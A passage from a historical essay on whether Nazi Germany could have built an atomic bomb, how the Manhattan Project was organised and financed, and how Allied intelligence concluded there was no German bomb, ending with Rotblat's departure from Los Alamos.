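| Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment works | $1.2 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5 |

The paper's ratio for Hanford, about half the cost of the V-2, agrees with this table, but its ratio for Oak Ridge, three times the cost of the V-2, does not. The Oak Ridge ratio would be correct at 5 marks to the dollar, the rate that Popp and de Klerk used in 2023. At the 1940 rate, the enrichment works cost one and a half times as much as the V-2.

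The correction weakens the economic case against a German uranium bomb, but the technical case remains. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of American electricity, which would have been about 3% of what Germany generated in 1943. Germany might have been able to supply that much power, but it could hardly have hidden the enormous plants from Allied bombers, and neither of its two main enrichment methods worked well enough to use in a plant. Even the Americans had enriched only enough uranium for one bomb by mid-August 1945.

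Plutonium looked more feasible. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost less than 60% as much as the V-2. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk estimated only about $20 million for each of the first bombs, but that figure spreads the cost of the plants over a year's production of 36. A country that wanted only three or four bombs would still have had to build piles, a separation plant and a laboratory first.

Time was the greater obstacle. German scientists learned in the summer of 1940 that a pile would produce the new element. To affect the war, Germany would have needed several bombs by June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. That left about four years, whereas the Allies took more than five from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum to their first test. Germany would have had to work faster than the Allies, with a smaller economy and under heavier bombing.

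The amount of plutonium a pile makes depends on its power. With natural uranium it is about three-quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt. A pile of 100 megawatts would therefore have needed

6,000 g ÷ (0.75 g × 100) = 80 days

to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. But Germany had nothing approaching such a pile. The first American heavy-water pile ran at only 0.3 megawatts, at which rate one bomb would have taken over 70 years. The Norwegian plant at its best would have needed almost three years to supply even that pile with heavy water.

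Germany would probably have had to put a pile and its separation plant in caverns to protect them from bombs, and prisoners would have handled the extremely radioactive fuel there. The V-2 programme had already used some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, of whom about a third died. Germany's one possible advantage was its experience with shaped explosive charges, which might have helped with implosion.

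Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if Germany had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940. They rate the chance of success as very low and describe their timetable as the most favourable imaginable, since it assumes no major delay, although the Americans had several. Germany would also have had to start just when it had defeated France and saw least need for a new weapon.

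Some physicists at the time feared much worse. Wigner warned that the Germans might build a 100-megawatt pile and have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. At one bomb every 80 days, the pile would have had to be running by early September 1941, when the Leipzig group had not yet measured any neutron gain.

### Claims that Germany tested a bomb

Karlsch published his claim of a German nuclear test in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005). Newspapers have since run similar stories, including one about an underground site in Austria where, according to a film-maker, atomic research took place. In *When bad history meets bad journalism*, Wellerstein (2015) takes Karlsch's archival work seriously and accepts from it that some Germans thought about implosion. But he finds the evidence too thin to show that an explosion took place, and the physics confused. A supposed wartime drawing of a German bomb, which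 Karlsch published with Walker, is labelled "plutonium", the American name for an element the Germans called 94, so the drawing must date from after the war.

Wellerstein's main objection is that "Big programs leave big traces." Hanford obtained about 225 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium it processed, so 6 kilograms required about 27 tons. The highest estimate of Germany's wartime production of uranium metal is about half that. A secret enrichment plant would have needed even more uranium and a great deal of power, and it would have left records of people, orders and deliveries. Neither Alsos nor later researchers found any such records, and at Farm Hall the leaders of the project plainly knew of no such success.

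### What mattered to a rival watching from outside

British and American officials could not know whether Heisenberg had moral objections to building a bomb, and they would have been unwise to rely on them. Reed points out that if Heisenberg had managed to tell Bohr that the Germans were not building a bomb, the Allies would probably have treated the message as disinformation and worked harder. It would have been no safer to assume that the German physicists were incompetent. The émigrés at Los Alamos knew their former colleagues well and thought they could solve the problem. They were right about the basic theory, which Heisenberg worked out in about a week.

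It was far more useful to know that the German government had not committed to building a bomb, because a commitment would have required tons of refined uranium, heavy water, large piles, a separation plant and the time of the country's best physicists. Yet German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the uranium project. In 1943 Heisenberg published a book of lectures on cosmic rays, and Soviet scientists concluded from it that Germany was not working on a bomb.

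A government that decides late to build a bomb cannot recover the years it has lost. The Americans needed three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to produce their first bombs, even with far greater resources than Germany and much of the research already done. If the Allies had known that summer that Germany had no working pile and no large plant under construction, they could have been fairly sure that it would not have a bomb before 1945. But this was hard to find out. Popp and de Klerk think that the facilities for making a few plutonium bombs could have been small enough to escape attention, and even a huge plant can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. German intelligence apparently never noticed Oak Ridge, where one contractor interviewed some 400,000 people for construction jobs.

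## How the Manhattan Project was organised

The Manhattan Project was a crash programme. It spent heavily to save time, pursuing several methods at once and starting construction before the research was finished. It had three main sites. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium; the reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. None of these sites existed in the summer of 1942, when the Army began to take over from Vannevar Bush's civilian scientists.

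### From Bush's scientists to the Army

Smyth records that in December 1941 Bush estimated the cost of pilot plants at four or five million dollars and proposed that the Army take charge once full-scale construction began. Until then, a few scientists divided the methods among themselves. Compton took piles and Lawrence took electromagnetic separation. According to *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021), an account of a university course, the chemist Harold Urey took gaseous diffusion and heavy water, and the engineer Eger Murphree took the centrifuge.

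In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that the best methods would be ready for pilot plants by the summer, and Roosevelt agreed that the War Department should then run the work. The Army chose Colonel James Marshall to lead it, and the project took its name from his first headquarters, in Manhattan. His superiors came to think he was too slow, and on 17 September they put Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, in charge of the whole project.

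Groves had been overseeing all Army construction in the United States, including the Pentagon. Reed notes that this work had taught him how the Washington bureaucracies operated and which companies could build and run large plants. According to Gosling, Groves moved to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a higher priority for materials within two days of his appointment.

Groves shared authority over the project. Since October 1941 Roosevelt had restricted atomic policy to himself and five others: the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. In September 1942 a conference of senior officials set up a Military Policy Committee to supervise the work, with Bush as chairman and Conant as his alternate. The committee's first major report, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), describes Groves as having executive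 charge and working closely with Conant. In practice Bush dealt with the president, Conant advised on the science, and Groves controlled the sites, contracts and money. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos under Groves. Few people besides these four could see the project as a whole, because Groves kept the work at each site separate for security.

The historian Norris argues that attention to a few famous scientists has obscured how much of the project was engineering and construction. Groves was an unpopular manager. *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* quotes a subordinate who called him "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for" but added that he would choose Groves again.

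### Priority and contractors

In wartime America, the War Production Board and the armed forces rated projects by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill orders in that sequence. A project therefore needed a high rating as well as money to get steel, copper or machine tools. According to the usual story, which *Groves takes command* repeats, the head of the board refused Groves the highest rating, then gave way when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to close for lack of support. Ord also dates the project's AA-1 rating to September 1942.

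According to Manhattan District (1947), the official history of the priorities programme, the project had a priority rating of AA-3 from July 1942, AA-2X from March 1943, and AA-1 only from 1 July 1944. On 26 September 1942 Groves's organisation received authority to put an emergency AAA rating on individual orders, but only those it could not otherwise fill in time. Officials kept the overall rating level with other war construction so that it would not attract attention. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Conant nevertheless regarded the AAA rating as a turning point. Bush's committee wrote in December 1942 that without the highest priorities, delays might make the project not worth continuing for use in the war.

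When the project's priority for materials was not enough, the engineers used substitutes. Copper was scarce, so they wound the magnets of the electromagnetic plant with more than 12,000 tons of silver borrowed from the Treasury.

Private companies did most of the building and all of the large-scale production. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photographic company Kodak, operated it. A committee of industrial engineers that reviewed the project in November 1942 recommended giving each operating company full responsibility for its plant and matching authority over it.

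These companies were taking on risks that nobody could price. In his report, Bush asked Roosevelt to let the government pay all their costs and cover any loss, including from lawsuits. He mentioned claims that workers or neighbours might bring many years later and that a company would struggle to disprove, as well as a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area.

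### Several methods at once

On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of fissile material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

The project's leaders could not wait for better data, so they funded several methods of making fissile material. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter from Conant to Bush in the spring of 1942. Conant wrote that five methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily make one six months or a year slower than another, so discarding any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle describes all five as methods of separating uranium,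 but official reports from that year also count the pile as a method, so Conant probably did too. That October, Groves's rule was to build both methods if one was good and the other only promising.

Simple probability shows why this can make sense. If each method has a chance p of working in time, and the methods succeed or fail independently, then with n methods

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

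If each method has a 50% chance of success, two methods give a 75% chance that at least one works, three give 87.5% and four give about 94%. Each additional method costs roughly as much as the one before but adds only half as much to the chance of success. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied such projects in the 1950s and concluded that the benefit falls quickly after three or four methods. The calculation overstates the benefit if the methods can fail for the same reason. For example, all the enrichment plants would have been too small if the critical mass had turned out to be ten times the estimate.

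In 1959 Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, used the atomic bomb as his main example of parallel development. He thought the approach worthwhile when nobody knows enough to choose with confidence and there is no time to try the alternatives one after another. But he had in mind cheap early studies, after which managers would cut the list. In June 1942 the project's leaders hoped to do this, going from four methods to one or two within six months. By December they had dropped only the centrifuge, and the newly formed Military Policy Committee thought it unsafe to drop more, so the project carried three methods into construction.

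| Method | Plan in December 1942 | Estimated cost | Eventual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1 kg of uranium-235 a day | $150 million | About $480 million |
| Piles | Up to 1 kg of plutonium a day | $100 million | About $390 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | 100 g of uranium-235 a day | $10 million | About $440 million |
| Whole programme | | $400 million | $1.83 billion |

The eventual cost of the piles comes from Popp and colleagues, and the other eventual costs are calculated from Ord's total and percentages. The eventual costs include operation, whereas the estimates for individual plants cover only construction. The difference is still striking for electromagnetic separation, which cost over 40 times the first estimate. The reviewing engineers had considered it impractical at full scale, because producing a kilogram a day would have needed at least 22,000 separation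 tanks. They wanted only a small plant to make samples for the physicists, but said a fivefold improvement in each tank would change their view. They thought gaseous diffusion was the most likely method to succeed and piles were possibly the quickest. The electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

The committee forecast dates much more accurately than costs. It thought there was an extremely small chance of producing one bomb per month before June 1944 and a good chance of reaching that rate by the end of June 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

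The case of the centrifuge suggests that pursuing several approaches in parallel may not protect a project against bad choices. In 1940, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, researchers considered the centrifuge one of the two most promising ways to separate uranium on a large scale. The project cut it back to limited research in December 1942, and Groves ended that research in late 1943. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then tried only small changes to it. The centrifuge later became the most efficient method, so Conant's warning about betting on the slower horse applied to the one method the committee discarded. However, there is no evidence that the centrifuge could have been ready by 1945.

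### The enrichment plants work in series

Construction of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, code-named Y-12, began in February 1943. Its first production unit started up that November but performed very badly. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was a bigger gamble. Gosling points out that when the project authorised it in late 1942, the process had not yet produced any sample of enriched uranium. The design called for thousands of stages, but the committee chose not to wait for a ten-stage trial plant. The engineers then spent more than a year struggling to make metal barriers with millions of tiny holes, and could not feed gas into K-25 until January 1945.

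By the spring of 1944 neither plant was producing anything close to what Los Alamos needed. Help came from outside the project, from the physicist Philip Abelson, who had been working on thermal diffusion for the Navy. According to the Department of Energy, reviewers in early 1943 had favoured expanding his work but not replacing gaseous diffusion with it, and Abelson had carried on separately.

In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could enrich uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further. Groves quickly hired the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's plant. The new plant, S-50, used steam from the existing power station beside K-25.

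Slight enrichment in S-50 was useful because Y-12 could process only a certain amount of uranium a day, however enriched it was. Popp and colleagues say that S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.86%. Each kilogram entering Y-12 then contained about a fifth more uranium-235, so the same equipment could produce roughly a fifth more. The early steps of enrichment also take a disproportionate amount of work, because so much uranium-238 has to be removed. Going from 0.7% to 3% takes a third of all the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

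By the spring of 1945 the plants were working in sequence. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* reports that S-50 enriched uranium to as much as 0.9% uranium-235, K-25 raised this to 1.1% at first and later to 7% and then 23% as more sections opened, and Y-12 raised it to up to 90%. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, kept adjusting how uranium moved between the plants as each one improved.

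Lenfle considers the combining of competing methods the most neglected lesson of the project. Earlier writers on parallel approaches, including Nelson, had assumed that managers would wait to see which approach was best and then choose it. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer combined the competing enrichment methods and added thermal diffusion, which the project had previously rejected. The reviewers of 1943 had missed this opportunity because they judged thermal diffusion as a complete method, and as one it was inferior. Lenfle adds that the combination was possible only because each plant took in and produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment. The uranium and plutonium routes had no such connection, so the project had to finish both or abandon one.

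### Building Hanford before the research was done

Groves also refused to let construction wait for science. He wrote in his memoirs that the project "could never afford the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step" before starting the next. DuPont took this approach furthest at Hanford, where its engineers designed and built the plant and developed its equipment while physicists and chemists were still doing the supporting research and X-10, a small trial pile at Oak Ridge, was still under construction.

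The project began acquiring land at Hanford in February 1943. By July 1944 the construction camp housed 45,000 people. The site was remote and conditions were poor, so workers kept leaving. DuPont interviewed over 262,000 applicants and hired more than 94,000 to maintain an average workforce of 22,500.

The first Hanford pile sustained a chain reaction in late September 1944, about 19 months after the land purchases began. Within hours of reaching substantial power, it began to lose power, and then it stopped. The cause was xenon-135, which forms when one of the products of fission decays. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium-235 does. It also decays within hours, so the pile recovered after a shutdown and then lost power again. X-10 had run at too low a power for the effect to be noticeable.

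Adding more uranium made up for the lost neutrons, and DuPont had left room for it. The physicists' design called for about 1,500 fuel channels, but the company's cautious engineers had built 2,004. Without the spare channels, DuPont would have had to redesign and rebuild the piles. A slower project would have found the problem in a high-power prototype. DuPont had skipped that step, and the extra capacity served as insurance against problems a prototype would have revealed. The other two piles started in December 1944 and February 1945.

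The three piles had a nominal power of 250 megawatts each. At three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, their combined output was:

750 MW × 0.75 g = 562.5 g a day

Popp and colleagues put the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb at 6.3 kilograms, slightly above the figure Reed uses:

6,300 g ÷ 562.5 g a day ≈ 11 days

Hanford could supply a bomb about every 11 days once the piles and separation plants were running steadily, or slightly faster when operators ran the piles above their nominal power. It reached this rate by the end of 1945.

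Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, cost about three times as much as Hanford, which made plutonium, and produced material for far fewer bombs. It had made some 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for one gun bomb, and another 165 kilograms by the end of the year. A gun bomb needed about ten times as much material as an implosion bomb. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, calls the uranium bomb "little more than a one-off gimmick", because the United States could not have followed it quickly with others. On 30 July 1945 Groves expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year, most of them plutonium.

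### The crisis of 1944 at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer also pursued parallel approaches to bomb design. His first priority was a gun-type plutonium bomb, since a gun design that worked for plutonium would need only small changes for uranium. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion as a backup. An even smaller group worked on the theory of a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

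At first the physicists had only tiny samples of plutonium, made in the Berkeley cyclotron. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first samples from X-10. Emilio Segrè's group found that this plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as the cyclotron samples, because it contained more plutonium-240. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) describes how poor some of the laboratory's other measurements were. The physicist Robert Wilson thought the state of the basic data on plutonium fission "a disgrace". Segrè's result, however, held up under three months of checking and ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb.

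The project was then in serious trouble on both routes to a bomb. It had a workable gun design but hardly any enriched uranium. Hanford was expected to produce plenty of plutonium, which the project had no way to detonate. Spending had reached $100 million a month, and according to the Department of Energy, it was far from clear whether the plants could make enough of either material before the war ended.

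On 18 July Oppenheimer told Groves that work on the plutonium gun should stop immediately, but in a way that let the laboratory resume it within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. Two days later he gave implosion "all possible priority", while keeping everything essential to the uranium gun. Within weeks he had reorganised most of the laboratory. Two new divisions formally began work on 14 August, one led by Robert Bacher for the physics of the weapon and the other by the chemist George Kistiakowsky for its explosives.

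By then Neddermeyer had been experimenting with implosion for a year. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that it was more promising than most people at Los Alamos had thought, and in February 1944 Peierls brought a method for calculating how shock waves behave. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) describes how the laboratory ran these calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Work on the gun had become routine engineering, so Oppenheimer could take people off it without endangering the uranium bomb.

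The remaining problems were mostly unfamiliar to nuclear physicists. The explosive blocks had to focus their shock waves inwards like lenses, and dozens of detonators had to fire at the same instant. Teams often tried different approaches to the same problem, and they ran hundreds of experiments over the following months. Oppenheimer settled the design only around the end of February 1945.

Most of the scientists would not trust an implosion bomb without a full-scale test. A failure over enemy territory could have handed the enemy a large amount of plutonium. Groves was reluctant to use up scarce material on a test, but he agreed. He had a 214-ton steel vessel made to catch the plutonium if the nuclear explosion failed. The gun-type uranium bomb needed no such test, since the laboratory had tested its components separately.

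### Costs and workforce

Ord puts American spending from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including $76 million for converting bombers and training their crews. About half of this was spent in 1944, roughly 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) that year. Elsewhere Ord puts peak spending at about a two-thousandth of GDP, which is right only if one month's spending is divided by a whole year's GDP.

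| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 60% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 26% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 24% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | 1% |
| – X-10, trial pile | 1% |
| – Other | 8% |
| Hanford | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 1% |

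The Manhattan Project was expensive for a single weapon but a small part of American spending on the war. Its total cost equalled nine days of that spending, or a third of what the United States spent on tanks. About two-thirds of the project's money went on construction.

The project employed 125,000 people at its peak, but so many workers left and had to be replaced that about 485,000 worked on it in all, by Wellerstein's estimate. Between 6,000 and 10,000 of them were scientists, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which Ord consulted. Scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost, but Ord warns that this understates its importance, because the government could hire more builders but could not have produced many more first-rate physicists within six years at any price.

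The United States could have saved more than half the project's money by pursuing only the plutonium route, but nobody could have known this when the decisions were being made. In July 1944 the plutonium route looked more likely to fail than the uranium one.

### Why the project succeeded

By December 1942 Fermi's pile had proved that a chain reaction was possible, and the physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. They were less sure of plutonium and expected to need about half a kilogram of it to find out. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerned quantities, materials and machinery, and more money could reduce it by paying for more experiments and plants.

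Progress towards the goal was also easy to measure. The engineers who reviewed the project in 1942 could compare very different processes by how many kilograms of material each would deliver per month, at what cost and by what date. Nichols used the same measure to decide every few weeks which plant should feed which. Without it, the managers could hardly have known that three individually disappointing plants would work well together.

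Comparison with the other wartime programmes suggests that industrial capacity and political commitment were both necessary to build the bomb. British scientists understood the bomb before the Americans did, and their government wanted one, but Britain could not spare the factories and workers. Germany had more industry to draw on but never gave the work priority. The comparison is much less useful for judging Groves and Oppenheimer, because no other country got far enough during the war to need managers like them. Ord ranks their leadership among the project's most important resources, and Lenfle thinks that such a project needs somebody with the knowledge and power to move people and money between methods. Both claims are plausible, and the speed of the changes in the summer of 1944 supports them, but nobody can say how another competent general would have done with the same budget and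 priority.

The standard practice in project management is to divide a project into phases and approve each one only after the previous one has succeeded. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a co-author, who argue that the Manhattan Project fundamentally broke this rule. They report that experienced managers react with distaste when they hear how the project worked, and they think the profession has become too attached to control to run a project this way.

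Lenfle selected the Manhattan Project because it was a famous example of parallel approaches and a major breakthrough. A single case chosen for its success can show how managers combined several methods, but not how often similar gambles fail. The project nearly failed to produce a bomb before the war ended. If implosion had proved impossible, the United States would have had one uranium bomb in August 1945 and perhaps two or three more by the end of the year. If the enrichment plants had also stayed as unproductive as they were in early 1944, it would have had none, and historians might now cite the project as a warning against building factories before the research is done.

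Luck is only part of the explanation. Oppenheimer set up the implosion group and DuPont added spare channels at Hanford as precautions, before they knew what would go wrong. The project was luckier with thermal diffusion, which the Navy had kept developing. A crash programme can also succeed technically without being worth its cost. The V-2 rocket placed a similar burden on Germany's economy, and production eventually exceeded 600 rockets a month, but they were too inaccurate to have much military effect.

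Lenfle argues that wartime conditions do not limit the findings, because generous resources gave the managers more strategies to try. This is true of the techniques, such as combining methods or shifting staff between them, but not of the decision to use them on such a scale. Nelson himself wrote that if time is not very important, more background research should come before any development. Speed mattered so much to the Americans because they feared a German bomb, though they had very little evidence of German progress. In the same report that asked for another $315 million, Bush's committee told Roosevelt that Germany might be as much as a year ahead and that its actual progress was "substantially unknown".

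## When the Allies learned there was no German bomb, and why the work continued

American scientists had spent the six months before that report trying to find out what Germany was doing, and had learned almost nothing. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs would be ready. The German army had decided to give up the project six months earlier. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein points out that Compton had no intelligence from Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own. The assumption was prudent, but it also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

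### Estimates without spies

Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, that the scientists first tried to do the spying themselves. Harold Urey reasoned that Germany had a year's start and that a separation plant took two years to build, so a German plant would be running by the summer of 1943. Szilárd reported that the Germans might already have a chain reaction. A friend in Switzerland had told him this after hearing it from the son of a German physicist, who had heard it from his father.

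Bush looked for signs of the electricity supply a separation plant would need. He found no German power station that had grown enough to suggest one, but a plant could have drawn on the existing grid, so by September he had given up on the method. That autumn Hans Bethe and the physicist Victor Weisskopf proposed kidnapping Heisenberg during a visit to Zurich. They had first thought of sending someone to talk to him, but the visitor's questions would have revealed the American project. The military rejected the kidnapping plan.

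Investigating the German programme required both scientific knowledge, which the intelligence services lacked, and skill in spying, which the scientists lacked. Army intelligence, naval intelligence and the new Office of Strategic Services (OSS) each collected fragments of information and hardly cooperated. In September 1943, 15 months after Compton's warning, General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, asked Groves to take charge of all foreign atomic intelligence. Until then, the United States had no organisation whose main job was to check the warning.

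### What the British concluded

The British had been watching the German programme since April 1940, when the MAUD Committee drew up a list of the German scientists who would be needed to build a bomb. They obtained German journals through neutral countries and checked which physicists were still teaching at German universities. They also had a spy, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer.

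By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress towards a bomb. Heisenberg's movements were much easier to follow than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons programme, and they saw no industrial effort on the scale a bomb required. They knew that Germany had seized Belgian uranium and wanted Norwegian heavy water, but they found no evidence linking these materials to a large plant.

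Groves's staff received this assessment, and he did not accept it. On 17 January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's military representative in Washington, agreeing that a German weapon was unlikely but adding that Germany's supply of raw material and its scientists' early interest "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the danger. The British were looking for evidence of a production programme, while Groves wanted another explanation for every fact that might suggest one. Because Germany did have uranium and its physicists had been interested, little short of entering the country could have satisfied him.

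*Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, discusses a later book by Houghton on the same subject. One contributor, Joshua Rovner, partly defends this caution. He argues that a false alarm about Germany would have done little harm, while missing a real bomb could have been disastrous. That is a fair reason to keep spying but a weaker one to keep building, because the American programme was about to spend more in a year than in all its previous history. Rovner also finds that Groves and other officials repeatedly played down reassuring information.

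What officials told Congress lagged behind the intelligence. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few selected members that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany". Bush, who was present, added that the Americans were probably now well ahead because German industry had been heavily bombed. Wellerstein notes the change of tense. By then officials were using the German threat to justify what they had already spent.

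### Why silence looked like concealment

The Allies learned a good deal about German rockets, because people on the ground could see the test flights, but almost nothing about German uranium work. According to Houghton, the Americans inferred that Germany was guarding this work with special care because it considered it so important. German scientific journals carried articles on atomic physics and isotope separation that American censors would have stopped, so the Americans decided that Germany was publishing them as a deception. Soviet scientists correctly took the same openness at face value.

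The mistake is easier to see in a formula. Let p be the probability, before any search, that Germany has a bomb programme, and let d be the chance that the search would detect one. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability of a German programme is initially 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 47% if the search had a 10% chance of detecting a programme, and to 17% if it had an 80% chance. Finding nothing can therefore be very weak evidence against a programme, but it cannot make one more likely. The Americans of 1942 were right that German silence proved little, but they should not have treated it as a bad sign.

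The value of d depends on how large a bomb programme has to be, and American officials reasoned inconsistently about this. They assumed that Germany would censor its journals as they did, but not that it would need plants like theirs. Oppenheimer told Major Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, that a German might find a way to separate isotopes "in his kitchen sink". Groves feared that Germany would make plutonium quickly by using Jewish prisoners and ignoring the radiation. Neither possibility was absurd, but each month of construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford made it harder to believe that Germany could do the same work in a small, hidden programme.

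Furman's colleague Horace Calvert opened an office in London in January 1944 and began a much better search. His team estimated the output of the Czechoslovak uranium mine by measuring the ore heaps outside it in successive aerial photographs. The team also listed precious-metal refineries, pump manufacturers, laboratories and power plants in Axis countries, and crossed off each one only after showing that it had no part in atomic work. It found recent addresses for most of the German scientists it sought. If the Americans had started such a search in 1942, they could probably have been as confident as the British well before the end of 1943.

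Human testimony was less helpful. Niels Bohr reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about his conversation with Heisenberg in Copenhagen. Houghton assumes that Bohr gave the alarming version found in his later letters. If so, Bohr, the Allies' most distinguished witness, was describing a time before the German army withdrew from the programme. The best evidence would have been news of that withdrawal or of Speer's meeting in June 1942, and one informant in Army Ordnance or Speer's ministry could have supplied it.

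### Alsos and the papers at Strasbourg

Groves thought only people on the spot could settle the question. The Alsos mission began in Italy and found nothing conclusive there. After Rome fell in June 1944, the physicist Gian Carlo Wick showed an OSS agent a letter in which Heisenberg mentioned that his laboratory had moved to a wooded part of southern Germany.

By then Alsos had a new scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born nuclear physicist who spoke German and French and knew many of the people he would be looking for. He knew nothing about the progress of the Manhattan Project, so the Germans could not learn about it from him if they caught him, and he described himself as "expendable". Colonel Boris Pash, an intelligence officer, commanded the mission and got the scientists to their targets close behind the troops.

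Evidence from Paris and from the Philips factory in Eindhoven led Pash and Goudsmit to the University of Strasbourg, according to The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023). French armoured troops entered the city in November 1944. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had gone, but his papers, calculations and letters were still there. Big Think reports that Pash found several other physicists disguised as medics, who revealed nothing under questioning. Goudsmit concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

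Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation, and Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured the pile at Haigerloch, the remaining materials and the physicists whom the British later held at Farm Hall. Germany surrendered two weeks after Haigerloch fell. The public learned that there had been no German bomb only after the war. Time reported that Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that Germany's leading physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

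Houghton credits Groves's central control of intelligence for the finding that there was no German bomb. The scholars in the roundtable disagree, and they have the better argument. The Allies became certain by invading Germany, and no way of organising intelligence could have replaced that. The British had reached the right answer almost a year before Strasbourg without Groves's organisation or access to the laboratories, but they could not prove it.

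### Spending after the threat had faded

By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $930 million on the bomb in 1944, half of its total spending on the project, and all of it after British intelligence had judged the German project harmless. Some of this is inherent in a crash programme. The Americans had ordered the plants in 1942 and 1943, when they knew least about Germany, and paid for them later. By the time Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, workers had finished most of the construction, which was the larger part of the cost, so finishing the bomb was cheap compared with what the Americans had already spent. An official who ignored the money already spent could still have thought the rest worth paying, provided he had some use for the bomb.

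Groves wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria, that the government became more committed to using the bomb as more money and effort went into the project. He added that nobody seriously raised the possibility of not using it until after Germany's surrender. His own papers suggest that the subject came up earlier. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes his record of a conversation on 27 March 1945, in which the under-secretary of war asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that backing out would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

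### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the laboratory because the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, traces his doubts to a dinner in March 1944 with James Chadwick, the leader of the British team. Groves said there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. The remark shocked Rotblat because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands to hold back the German army. He stayed for several more months because, as he explained in a statement quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out a German shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave.

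The security staff responded by accusing Rotblat, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the conversations in the file were invented, although he had broken a rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe. The head of security conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The official reason was concern for his wife, who was still in Poland, so his resignation looked like a family matter to colleagues who might otherwise have asked themselves whether to stay. Wellerstein notes that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, discusses other factors that may have contributed to the decision.

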